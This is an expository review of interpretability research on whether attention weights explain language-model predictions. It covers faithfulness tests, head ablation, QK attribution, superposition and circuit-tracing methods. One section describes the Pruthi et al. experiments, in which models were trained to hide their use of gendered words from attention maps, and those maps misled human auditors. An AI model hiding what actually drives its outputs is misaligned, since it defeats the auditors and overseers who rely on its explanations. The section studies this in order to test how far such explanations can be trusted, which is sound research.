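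Jain and Wallace, who wanted faithful explanations, revised their paper after Wiegreffe and Pinter published an early critique online. In the final version, they concede that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the substitute weights, and that how strongly attention should correlate with other measures is a matter of judgement. But they maintain that a model with several explanations should highlight all of them, and that nobody can conclude from a map that the model made its prediction because it attended in that way.

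Jacovi and Goldberg trace the dispute to unstated assumptions. Jain and Wallace's test assumes that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs must have reasoned similarly, so its explanations should match. Wiegreffe and Pinter rely more on the assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Serrano and Smith's test erases weights, and similar tests that erase words assume that each part of the input contributes independently. Jacovi and Goldberg don't endorse any of these assumptions, and each can fail. The last one fails when a text contains two sentences that are each enough to classify it, because removing only one has no effect.

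A faithful explanation need not be unique, but it should predict what happens when someone changes the thing it names. By that standard, the 2019 results are evidence against reading a recurrent classifier's attention weights as the cause of a given decision, though the weights may still be informative on average. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the dispute, and *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) still describes the question as contested.

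### Models trained to hide what they use

An auditor who checks a map for signs of bias needs to know whether a developer could fake it. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to keep attention away from certain words while still using them. They added a penalty to the usual training loss:

$$R=-\lambda\log(1-m)$$

Here m is the total weight on the forbidden words. At m = 0.99 the penalty is 4.6λ, and at m = 0.01 it is 0.01λ. In one task, the model had to use biographies to distinguish surgeons from other physicians. Pruthi and colleagues had removed most of the female surgeons and most of the other male physicians from the data, so that words such as "she" and "Mr" would help predict the occupation. The table shows results for λ = 0.1.

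| Model and task | Accuracy without the forbidden words | Ordinary training: accuracy, weight on them | With the penalty: accuracy, weight on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, surgeon or physician | 93.3% | 96.4%, 50.3% | 96.4%, 0.08% |
| LSTM, gender from pronouns | 63.3% | 100%, 96.8% | 100%, under 0.000001% |
| BERT, gender from pronouns | 72.8% | 100%, 80.8% | 99.9%, under 0.001% |
| LSTM, sentiment | 49.1% | 76.9%, 77.7% | 60.6%, 0.04% |
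| BERT, sentiment | 50.4% | 90.8%, 59.0% | 90.9%, under 0.01% |

Accuracy with the forbidden words removed shows how well a model could do if it ignored them. Almost every penalized model did much better than that, so it must have used them. Hiding that use can reduce accuracy, as it did for the LSTM on sentiment.

When Pruthi and colleagues set the LSTM's remaining attention weights on the pronouns to zero, it still identified gender correctly over 99% of the time, because it had moved the information to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. A simpler network that couldn't mix information between words dropped to about 50% in the same test. This network had made the pronouns' vectors much longer, so that a tiny weight still had a large effect. Kobayashi's norm-based analysis would reveal this kind of contribution.

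BERT is a transformer, so this problem isn't confined to recurrent models. In the BERT experiments, the forbidden words and the other words couldn't attend to each other, so neighbours couldn't carry the information. Pruthi and colleagues demonstrate the hiding mechanisms only in other networks, so it is less clear how BERT kept its accuracy. These results show that low attention to a word doesn't prove that a model ignores it. They don't show that ordinary training hides a model's use of words in this way, because these models were trained with a penalty on attention to the forbidden words.

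Pruthi and colleagues also asked three graduate students to judge whether gender had influenced the predictions of three LSTM models: an ordinary one, one trained with the penalty, and one trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. The students saw 50 biographies from each model, with the words highlighted by attention weight. All three models used gender and were about 96% accurate, but the students said gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the other two models' predictions. They also rated, from 1 to 4, how well the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions. The penalized model scored 2.67, close to the ordinary model's 3.00. The model trained by Wiegreffe and Pinter's method scored 1.00 because it tended to put all the weight on one uninformative word.

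This study is very small, although the participants agreed almost perfectly. It shows that a false map can mislead people about what a model uses, but it doesn't test whether an accurate map helps them predict a model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a design that could test this, called forward simulation, in which people see the input and the explanation and guess the model's output.

### Why transformer heads need their own tests

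In the recurrent classifiers, the LSTM carries information between words, and attention only combines its outputs. A small weight on a word is therefore weak evidence of whether its information got through. In a transformer, only attention moves information between positions. If every head in every layer is blocked from attending to a token, as in Bogdan's experiments on reasoning traces, nothing from that token can reach later positions.

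A transformer may have hundreds of attention heads, and changing one head's weights may have no visible effect on the prediction because another head supplies the same information. So the negative results for recurrent classifiers don't carry over to a single transformer head, but that doesn't mean the head's weights matter.

The claims also differ, since the 2019 dispute was about which input words explain a decision. A claim about a head is usually narrower, for example that it works as an induction head. Researchers can test this by blocking the particular links involved, as Crosbie and Shutova did, and in their test the weights clearly mattered. Many other tests remove the whole head.

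### Removing whole heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from trained transformers without retraining them. One model translated English into French and had 96 heads in the part that processes the English sentence. Removing these one at a time changed the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, by a statistically significant amount in only eight cases, and in four of those the score rose.

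"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" also cuts single layers down to their best head. In a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, this never changed accuracy significantly. Most layers of the translation model could also be cut with little loss, but cutting the last layer of attention from the French output to the English input lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points, from 36.05. Maps of this kind of attention resemble word alignments, so they belong to a part of the model that depends on several heads.

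To remove heads from all layers together, Michel and colleagues ranked them by how sensitive the loss is to each head's output:

$$I_h=\mathbb{E}_x\left|\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

Here Att_h(x) is the output of head h on input x, and 𝓛 is the loss. The product estimates how much the loss would change if the head's output shrank toward zero. The absolute value keeps inputs where the head helps from cancelling out inputs where it hurts. When the lowest-ranked heads were removed first, about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's could be deleted with no noticeable harm. Performance fell sharply after that, so many heads that could be removed individually could not all be removed together.

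Removing one head at a time can miss heads that the model uses. Suppose two heads both bring the same word's information to a position, and the prediction breaks only when both are removed. Removing just one will have no effect, even if its map is striking and the model uses the information it gathers. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) also cites work in which a head's effect depended on its context.

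In some models, a striking map seems to be a fair sign that a head is important. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) found that the most important and confident heads in translation models often had roles a linguist could describe. The method learned which heads to switch off, and it switched off the specialised heads last. In an English–Russian model, removing 38 of the 48 heads that read the input lowered the BLEU score by only 0.15 points.

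*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a possible theoretical reason why so many heads can be removed. In its simplified model, which has H heads and F hidden features to detect, about H − F heads could be removed with little loss, leaving roughly one per feature. This held for softmax-off-by-one and another modified softmax.

Removing a head tests its entire output, which depends on the values as well as the attention weights, so it can't show that one bright line on the head's map carried the information the prediction depended on.

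### Attention against random words in newer models

Newer tests compare attention with chance. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, studied seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. For each input, they kept the 20% of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and measured how much of the prediction survived:

$$\mathrm{NSR}=\frac{s(\text{kept tokens})-s(\text{empty input})}{s(\text{full input})-s(\text{empty input})}$$

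Here, s is the model's score for its original prediction. In their example, a film review scores 0.78 in full, 0.50 when empty and 0.72 when only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, so the two words preserve 0.22 / 0.28, or 79%, of the signal. They repeated the calculation with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of these sets that the explanation beats, and an explanation no better than random should win about half the time.

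The result depends on what happens to the other tokens. Basu and Chakraborty either deleted them or replaced them with tokens from other texts, leaving out words that would give away the answer.

| Model and task | Explanation | Win rate, deletion | Win rate, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, does one sentence follow from another? | Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, the same task | Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |
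| Qwen 2.5, the same task | Attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | Attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

For Llama 3.2 on the sentence task, attention does slightly better than gradients with deletion and much worse with replacement. Across the 28 combinations of model and English task, switching between deletion and replacement moved five attention results across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. Deletion leaves broken text unlike anything in training, and replacement may introduce misleading words, so a result that holds under both, as for Qwen, is much more convincing.

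Attention did reasonably well overall. In deletion tests, it beat gradients for all seven models on short review sentences. Explanations did worse than random tokens in 18 of 56 English cases, and 14 of those cases involved gradients. The ranking varied in other languages. On Arabic reviews, Mistral's attention won 72.6% of the time and its gradients 39.9%, while on French reviews LFM2 did better with gradients, by 73.4% to 59.6%.

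Language may not cause such differences. GPT-2's attention won 15.8% of comparisons on French reviews, but 37.6% on English reviews translated into French. Basu and Chakraborty also found almost no correlation between win rates and overlap with words that people marked as reasons, which supports treating faithfulness and plausibility as separate properties.

All these attention scores are averages over every layer and head, so they can only be used to test whether the model's average attention explains its answer. Averaging could easily hide a head that matters.

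### Raising the attention on chosen tokens

If average attention to a kind of token drives predictions, raising that attention should change the predictions. In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya tested this on articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they suspected of relaying context. They added a constant δ, as large as 2, to these tokens' attention scores in all heads and layers, then measured how quickly the influence of context faded with distance.

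At δ = 2, the average weight on such a token five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller Llama model. These increases of 16 to 24% are relative to a small average, so they don't mean that a fifth of all attention moved.

Only OPT-1.3B showed reliable improvement. It gained 2.8 percentage points at 15 tokens but lost 1.5 points at 40. The larger Llama model got worse by up to 5 points, in only two runs.

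The increase in weight is surprisingly small for so large a constant. If the boosted tokens held a share f of a row's weight beforehand, adding 2 to their scores should multiply each of their weights by

$$\frac{e^2}{1+(e^2-1)f}$$

An increase of about 20% would require f to be about 0.8 in a typical row. That seems high because attention sinks usually take much of the weight, so the change may have been weaker than intended.

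The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that raising attention to a whole class of tokens in every head doesn't reliably improve predictions. Particular links in particular heads could still matter, and some did in the blocking experiments on induction and retrieval heads.

### Agreement between models

Developers of many leading models keep the attention weights private, so outsiders might study an open model's maps instead. In June 2026, Chlenski and colleagues measured how well this would work for 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. The main task was to answer yes-or-no questions about a passage. The researchers deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" changed. For the five open models whose internals they could read, they also recorded the average attention to each sentence.

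They compared pairs of models by r², the share of the variation in one model's results that a straight-line relationship with the other's explains. The table shows medians over these pairs.

| Comparison | Whole sentences | Single words |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in one open model with attention in another | 0.904 | 0.801 |
| Effects of deletion in one model with those in another | 0.451 | 0.168 |
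| Attention in one model with effects of deletion in another | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Open models attend to much the same sentences, even when they disagree about which sentences affect the answer. The smallest Qwen model also had similar attention, although its predictions differed most from the others'. Random variation can't explain the lower agreement on the effects of deleting sentences, because repeated measurements of the same effects agreed with an r² of at least 0.913. Similar attention maps are therefore poor evidence that two models reach their answers in the same way.

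The figures in the last row probably understate how well attention weights identify the sentences that matter. An attention weight can't be negative, but deleting a sentence can push the answer toward either "yes" or "no". If three sentences have weights of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and deleting them moves the preference by 2, −2 and 0, the correlation is exactly zero, even though the two sentences that matter have the highest weights. Comparing the weights with the absolute size of each effect would be a fairer test.

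The averaging method also matters. Attention rollout gave similar results across models, but within a model those results were almost uncorrelated with a plain average of the weights (r² of at most 0.054). Two analysts using different methods could therefore each find a stable pattern but disagree about which sentences received the most attention.

Deleting text worked better for learning about a closed model, GPT-4o. Deletion tests on Qwen 2.5-14B identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time when one sentence strongly supported Qwen's answer, and 47% of the time on the remaining prompts. On the prompts with strong support, choosing by word overlap was right 63% of the time, and chance was 29%.

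## Finding out why a head attends where it does

An experiment can show that a prediction depends on particular attention links without showing why the head attended to those tokens rather than others. Explaining that has to start from the queries and keys, which most recent methods break down into features or other simple directions.

### Graphs that hold attention fixed

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. These graphs trace how a model arrived at one predicted token. The researchers first trained transcoders, which imitate a model's feed-forward networks using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A graph's nodes are mainly the features active on one prompt, and each edge shows how much one feature raised or lowered another's activation.

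To make these amounts add up, Ameisen and colleagues fixed the attention weights at the values recorded on that prompt. Elhage and colleagues had also fixed the weights, to separate the two circuits of a head. With the weights fixed, a graph includes what the OV circuits moved between positions but omits the QK circuits, which determined where each head attended.

For some prompts, attribution graphs omit the part that matters. In one prompt, the first sentence mentioned visits to "Aunt Sally" and the second broke off after "Aunt". Claude Haiku 3.5 continued with "Sally". An edge in the graph ran from the earlier "Sally" straight to the prediction, so the graph showed only that the word had appeared before. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended had the same problem. The model answered B, and the graph traced this to the letter B in the question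 without explaining why the model had attended to B instead of A or C. Ameisen and colleagues found many such prompts and called the graphs for them "essentially useless".

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added the missing step, called QK attribution. It relies on the attention score being bilinear, which means that if the vector at one position stays fixed, the score is a linear function of the vector at the other.

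A sparse autoencoder, another kind of dictionary network, rewrites the residual stream at each position as a sum of a few features. Multiplying out the two sums splits the score into one term for each pair of features, as in the HeadVis breakdown, and the researcher lists the pairs by size. Further terms come from a constant part of each vector and from whatever the dictionary fails to capture. (For rotary models, the calculation also has to include the rotation for the distance between the tokens.)

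Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". A head attends from the second "Mary" to "Sue". Let the second "Mary" have two features, "this token is Mary" and "name of an aunt or uncle", which the head's query matrix turns into (4, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 0, 0). Let "Sue" have the features "follows Mary" and "name of an aunt or uncle", which the key matrix turns into (2, 0, 0, 0) and (−0.1, 2, 0, 0). Here d = 4, so each dot product is divided by 2:

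| Feature of "Mary" | "Sue" follows Mary | "Sue" is the name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| This token is Mary | 4 | −0.2 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0 | 3 |

The four terms add up to 6.8. Adding the features first gives a query of (4, 3, 0, 0) and a key of (1.9, 2, 0, 0). Their dot product is 13.6, and half of that is again 6.8.

The numbers are invented, but Kamath and colleagues found this pattern when Claude Haiku 3.5 completed such a prompt. The match on "Mary" and the match on aunts' and uncles' names each raised the score for "Sue", and the cross terms were small, so at least two independent matches contributed to the head's attention to "Sue". The constant part of the query, which favoured names in general, also raised the score.

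A researcher also needs to know which heads to examine. For this, Kamath and colleagues calculate head loadings, the amount that each head contributes to an edge between two features in adjacent layers:

$$\text{loading}_h=a_s\,a_t\,\big(v_t^{\top}O_hV_h\,v_s\big)\,A_h$$

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their directions, V_h and O_h are the head's value and output matrices, and A_h is its attention weight between the two positions. With both activations at 1, a head with a weight of 0.8 and an OV term of 0.5 has a loading of 0.4. A head with a weight of 0.1 and an OV term of 3 has a loading of 0.3, so it contributes almost as much, even though its line on the map is faint.

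Head loadings require features in every layer. If two features are three layers apart and each layer has ten heads, then in each layer information can pass through one of the heads or bypass them all, which makes 11³ = 1,331 routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at each layer, so that every edge crosses only one layer. But effects passing through the feed-forward networks are then no longer linear, and an explanation of them may apply only to the prompt being studied.

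### "Aunt Sally" in two steps

Kamath and colleagues used QK attribution to follow both steps of induction in the "Aunt Sally" prompt. In the first step, certain heads attend from "Sally" back to the first "Aunt" and record at "Sally" that the preceding word was "Aunt". The heads' attention scores came mainly from "first name" features on the query side matching "title before a name" features on the key side. The key-side features respond to words such as "Aunt" and "Mr". The analysis left out position, so it doesn't explain how the model would choose among several titles.

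In the second step, heads attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" and copy the name. Two kinds of match raise the attention scores, one for any name and one for names of aunts and uncles. This matching is looser than the exact match on the preceding token that Chris Olah describes for induction heads in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025).

To test the second step, Kamath and colleagues chose the heads with high loadings, about 3 to 10% of all heads. They reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in these heads' QK circuits, leaving the features available to the rest of the model. When they removed the features completely from these circuits, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The features in the attribution therefore helped direct the attention.

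Kamath and colleagues probably had to change so many heads because other heads compensate. When one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer may start to do so. To check this, they fixed the attention weights of all the heads they weren't changing, and then needed to change fewer than half as many heads for the same effect. Removing a single head can therefore leave a prediction unchanged even if no other head had the same function beforehand, which makes the mild effects of single removals in Michel's experiments harder to interpret.

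### Correct answers and false statements

On the multiple-choice question, the heads that carried the letter B responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of that option. These heads always tended to attend to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the context required a choice. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed these features on option B and added them to option A or C, the model's answer changed accordingly. It remains unclear how the model identified 1945 as correct, because most of the relevant inputs came from the part of the activations that the dictionary couldn't reconstruct.

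When researchers asked a model whether a banana is yellow, some heads, which they call concordance heads, attended from the colour to "banana" because the two matched. Discordance heads did so when the two didn't match, as with "red". The researchers found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of bananas and compares it with the colour in the question, as one might have expected. When they added a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads, the concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

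The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Both groups of heads attend to the same word for opposite reasons, so a map averaged over heads could look almost the same for a true statement and a false one.

### Scores and competition

QK attribution explains a token's score, but the token's weight on an attention map also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. If "Sue" scores 6.8 and 20 other tokens score 0, "Sue" receives 98% of the weight. If one of the other tokens also scores 6.8, the weight on "Sue" falls to about 50%, even though its score and the feature pairs behind it are unchanged. A feature pair that adds 3 to every token's score would rank high on the list for "Sue" but have no effect on any weight.

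Kamath and colleagues can compute the pairs for every position, including those that lower a score, so they have the information about competing tokens. But they had no automatic way to identify which negative contributions mattered and had to look for them by hand.

### Four heads in Claude Haiku 3.5

A head's role on one prompt may be a small part of what it does. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues used HeadVis to study four heads of Claude Haiku 3.5 across a broad range of text, with QK attribution as one of their tools.

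The first was an induction head that matches rhymes. In a poem, it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". QK attribution showed a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matching a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit then raised the probability of another line break, so the head copied literally, as an ordinary induction head does, but matched more loosely. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, opposites, or corresponding items in two lists.

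The second head was already known to help the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it had two further functions. The model's tokenizer splits 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attended from the second part to the first. It also joined the parts of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed a separate cluster for each function, and the three together covered most of the examples.

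The maps and attributions suggested that the head handled all years from 1000 to 1999, but when Luger and colleagues tried every year in the same sentence, it attended strongly only for years up to 1986. So an explanation can fit every example inspected and still give wrong predictions for new inputs.

The third head carried the answer in multiple-choice questions, but none of its strongest examples in ordinary text were questions of that kind. It also attended to relevant content when the model labelled the sentiment of a text or continued a dialogue, and in each case its OV circuit copied the content the head attended to. Its activations formed one continuous cloud with no separate clusters.

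Different features were involved in each setting, but Luger and colleagues think the head has one general function, selecting content marked as relevant, rather than many functions that look alike. Their evidence is that features such as "correct answer", which point in almost unrelated directions in the residual stream, became similar once multiplied by the head's key matrix. They aren't fully convinced, because they examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on the rest.

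The fourth head mostly attended between places, people and teams. From "Madrid" it attended to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, more than to Modrić, who did. Luger and colleagues then wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was not. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. Random choice would have picked the foreign city 20% of the time.

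The head's query and key matrices explain this preference. In the residual stream, the vectors for a country and its cities are somewhat similar, with an average cosine of 0.17. After multiplication by the two matrices, the average cosine between a country's query and its own cities' keys was −0.47, while it was 0.01 for cities in other countries. The head therefore suppresses attention to members of the same set, and the odd one out receives more weight because its score isn't lowered.

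### A Zambian feature on the word "a"

On ordinary text, the fourth head's maps were much harder to read. In one passage, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87. A reader would probably dismiss this link as noise or compare it to an attention sink.

QK attribution gave a different explanation. The pair that contributed most to the attention score was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". The passage described a trip to Zambia and had mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. Luger and colleagues found an earlier head that attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and wrote Zambian features at "a". The later head responded to those features, and the word "a" was irrelevant.

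They tested this by replacing "Ivory Coast" with other places. The weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08 with "Zambia" and to 0.10 with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital. The median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. A mismatch with Zambia therefore makes attention more likely, but something else must also contribute to the much higher weight for "Ivory Coast".

Brunner's measurements had shown that the vectors in deep layers of BERT mix information from many tokens. The Zambian example shows that, as a result, a line on a map can have the correct labels at both ends even though the information that caused the link came from a third word. Luger and colleagues regard their account of this head as partial, since many of its examples don't clearly fit the odd-one-out pattern and some don't involve places.

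### Several functions in one head, one function in several

Heads are convenient to study because each one has its own map, but a model need not divide its work by head. The line-width head has at least three functions, so any single description of it will be wrong for much of its behaviour. A head can separate its functions more easily than a single neuron can, because its output is a vector with many entries. It can write year information in one direction and word information in another, and later layers can read either one.

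The opposite problem is attention superposition, in which several heads share one function and each head also takes part in others. Suppose one head puts a weight of 0.6 on a name and 0.4 on a comma, while a second puts 0.1 on the name, 0.4 on the comma and 0.5 on an attention sink. If their OV circuits write the same information with opposite signs, the comma's contributions cancel, leaving a net weight of 0.5 on the name. Neither head's map shows this selective attention to the name.

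In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues used multi-token transcoders to look for superposition. Each transcoder feature reads something at one position, moves it using its own weighted combination of the layer's attention maps, and writes it at another position. The weights can be negative, as in the example with the comma. They trained 100,000 features on one layer of an 18-layer model and compared them with a version that tied each feature to a single head. To reach the same error, the restricted version usually needed two to four times as many active features, and these more often linked tokens with no apparent connection.

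Restricting a model nearly always makes it fit worse, so the comparison is only suggestive. In a report they present as preliminary, Jermyn and colleagues call it a moderate reason to believe in superposition. They also found signs that functions are spread over several layers. A dictionary trained jointly on the values of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate dictionaries.

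Some of the transcoder's features were easy to describe. One attended to surprising items, such as a few 2s in a long list of 1s. But the method takes the model's attention maps as given, so it can show what information the heads moved together without explaining why they attended where they did.

Jermyn and colleagues therefore also tried to learn matching pairs of query and key features that would reproduce a head's map. They couldn't get an accurate map from a small number of simple pairs. About a thousand induction features provided nearly all of the accuracy, and adding more hardly helped. The induction features were often specific, such as ones that matched surnames or syllables in words that start with C or K.

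### Replacing a layer with thousands of small heads

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa, which replaces an attention layer with many small units trained to reproduce the layer's output. Each unit gathers a single number from earlier positions and writes it in a single direction. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 units replace the 32 heads of a layer, and only the 128 most active contribute at any token. Unlike a multi-token transcoder, Lorsa learns new queries and keys.

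Many units were narrower versions of known heads. In the small model Pythia-160M, one performed induction only for the word "you", and others only for surnames or abbreviations. In Llama-3.1-8B, six units carried the two numbers in "36 + 62 =" to the end of the prompt, three for each number. For the first number, one unit responded to values from 27 to 43, another to a last digit of 4, 5 or 6, and a third to a last digit of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. No single unit represents the number, so a map of any one unit would show only part of what the model retrieved.

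He and colleagues also report that about a quarter of the units drew on several original heads, which they take as evidence of superposition. The "you" unit, for example, came almost equally from two heads in the same layer, but both are recognisable induction heads. Luger and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which the function must make no sense in any one head and become clear only when several are combined. As of May 2026, they knew of no confirmed case of this in a real language model.

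Lorsa doesn't fully explain attention either. Giving every unit its own small QK circuit made the results much worse, so in the Llama version, groups of 128 units share one full-size circuit. Most units were also inactive. Each unit writes in only one direction, so the method has to split a broad function such as copying into many pieces. Luger and colleagues think such a function may be better understood as a whole.

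In a later version of the paper, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a kind of induction head that works on characters instead of whole tokens. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa units with transcoders. For each unit, the graph lists the query and key features that contributed most to its attention, which the March 2025 graphs did not show.

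### Testing for a chosen property

A researcher who suspects that a head matches a particular property can look for it without training a dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, collect queries together with keys that share the property and keys that don't, keeping everything else as similar as possible. They multiply every entry of each query q by every entry of its key k, average the resulting tables, and subtract:

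$$\Delta C=\mathbb{E}\big[qk^{\top}\mid\text{match}\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[qk^{\top}\mid\text{no match}\big]$$

Suppose the first entry of each vector is 1 for fruit and −1 for animals, and the second holds unrelated information. The product of the first entries is 1 for every match and −1 for every mismatch, so the averages of the two groups differ by 2. The other products have the same average in both groups, so their difference is 0. When the directions that encode the property don't line up with single entries, a standard matrix method called the singular value decomposition can recover them.

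In Llama 3.1-8B, Lee and colleagues applied this method to heads that attend to all the items of a requested category in a list. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each corresponded to one direction. Swapping the components along these five directions between the keys of two items moved much of the attention from one item to the other, while swapping five random components moved far less. Some attention did not move, so the heads must also use other information.

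They also studied prompts in which nine objects are in nine labelled boxes and the model has to find the box with a given object, such as the jam. Some heads matched both the word "jam" and its place in the list. Order took up two or three dimensions and word identity nine or ten. Swapping both components moved most of the attention to another box, while swapping only one moved less. An attention map would look the same whether a head found the box by word or by order.

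Lee and colleagues could then calculate how much of each score came from order, how much from the word, and how much neither explained. In one example, part of the score favoured the wrong box, a mistake that the softmax could have hidden. However, the method can only find properties that someone has thought of in advance, and the model may not divide information into those same properties. In small trained heads with known properties, the method recovered the right number of dimensions only when the head had enough room to keep the properties separate.

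### Tracing what caused a weight

ACC++ addresses the competition that QK attribution leaves out. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, start by splitting a head's combined query-key matrix into pairs of directions with the singular value decomposition. If u_k and v_k are the k-th pair and σ_k is its strength, then, apart from the scaling by √d, the score is

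$$s=\sum_k (x\cdot u_k)\,\sigma_k\,(v_k\cdot x')$$

ACC++ then works out what each earlier head and feed-forward network contributed in each direction, and treats each contribution as a candidate signal. It ranks the candidates by their estimated effect on the attention weight after the softmax. It then removes them in that order, recalculating the weight each time, until the weight falls below a threshold. A signal that raises all the scores equally does not change the weight, so it ranks low.

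Repeating this for each head found along the way gives a circuit for a single prompt, using one run of the model. The main test used sentences that name two people and then have one of them give something away. If Mary and John are out shopping and John hands over a bottle, the model should name Mary as the person who receives it. For Gemma-2 2B, the average circuit had 215 links, compared with 7,086 for an earlier version of the method that used the scores before the softmax. For GPT-2, the number fell from 639 to 154.

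Franco and colleagues had a language model describe each signal and a judge model check whether the description distinguished the texts with the strongest signal from random texts. The description passed this test for 63% of signals in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models. The test is lenient, since a vague description could pass it.

The most useful result for reading attention maps concerns a GPT-2 head in layer 9 that attends from the end of a sentence to the name that correctly completes it. If the sentence begins with Jack and Kelly and then has Jack giving something away, the answer is Kelly, and signals described as "second item in a parallel pair" lead the head to her name. When the answer is the first name in the pair, those signals don't help, and the head receives more general signals about repeated structure. The head attends to the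 correct name in both cases but for different reasons, so an explanation based on one kind of sentence would be wrong for the other.

ACC++ depends on a threshold that Franco and colleagues set by a rule of thumb. It also stops tracing at feed-forward networks, so if one of these wrote an important signal, the method identifies the network but not what caused it to write the signal.

### What remains unsolved

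Luger and colleagues say that the study of attention lags behind that of feed-forward networks. Transcoders can split a feed-forward network into imperfect but mostly understandable features, each of which reads one direction and writes one. Nobody knows how to split an attention layer in the same way, or what its natural units would look like. Luger and colleagues expect them to resemble heads, perhaps of a different size.

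They suggest the line-width head as a first test for any method that splits heads. A successful method would find three smaller heads, one for each function, that together reproduce the original output. They think researchers first need a convincing real example of superposition, because artificial models of it may not resemble what happens in trained models.

The head that selects relevant content may instead already be a natural unit but too complex to describe. A head's score can depend on as many independent pairs of directions as its query vectors have entries, often 64 or 128. Luger and colleagues think many units may need only two to six pairs, a number researchers have managed to interpret before, but some may need nearly all of them.

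Luger and colleagues also don't know how often heads use competition between tokens to set priorities. A head could attend to one kind of token when it is present and to another kind otherwise, just by giving the first kind higher scores. They examined one pair of tokens at a time, so they would have missed any such rule.
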